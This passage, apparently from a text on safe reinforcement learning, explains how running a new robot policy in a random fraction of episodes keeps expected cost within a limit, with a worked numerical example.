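A user can also limit the harm of a direct test by running the new policy in only some of the episodes. Suppose that earlier tests have shown the baseline's cost to be at most 40. The limit is 50, and no policy can cost more than 200. Before each episode, the robot draws lots and runs the new policy with probability $q$. Its expected cost is then at most $40+160q$, which stays within the limit if $q$ is at most one sixteenth. This holds for any new policy, however bad, and whatever the critic's errors. (Liu and colleagues use the same kind of mixture in their proof, to compare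 the agent's reward with that of the best policy.)

At this rate, collecting 150 test episodes requires running about 2,400 episodes in total. If the average cost of the test episodes is 45, adding the margin of 20 from the table gives an upper bound of 65 on the new policy's true cost, and $q$ can rise to 0.4. A user who checks the results repeatedly needs a stricter confidence level for each check to keep the total chance of error at 5 percent.

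The expected cost meets the limit only because the draw happens before the episode. Once the robot has drawn the new policy, its expected cost for that episode can be as high as 200. When the agent proposes another policy, the test must restart at one episode in sixteen.
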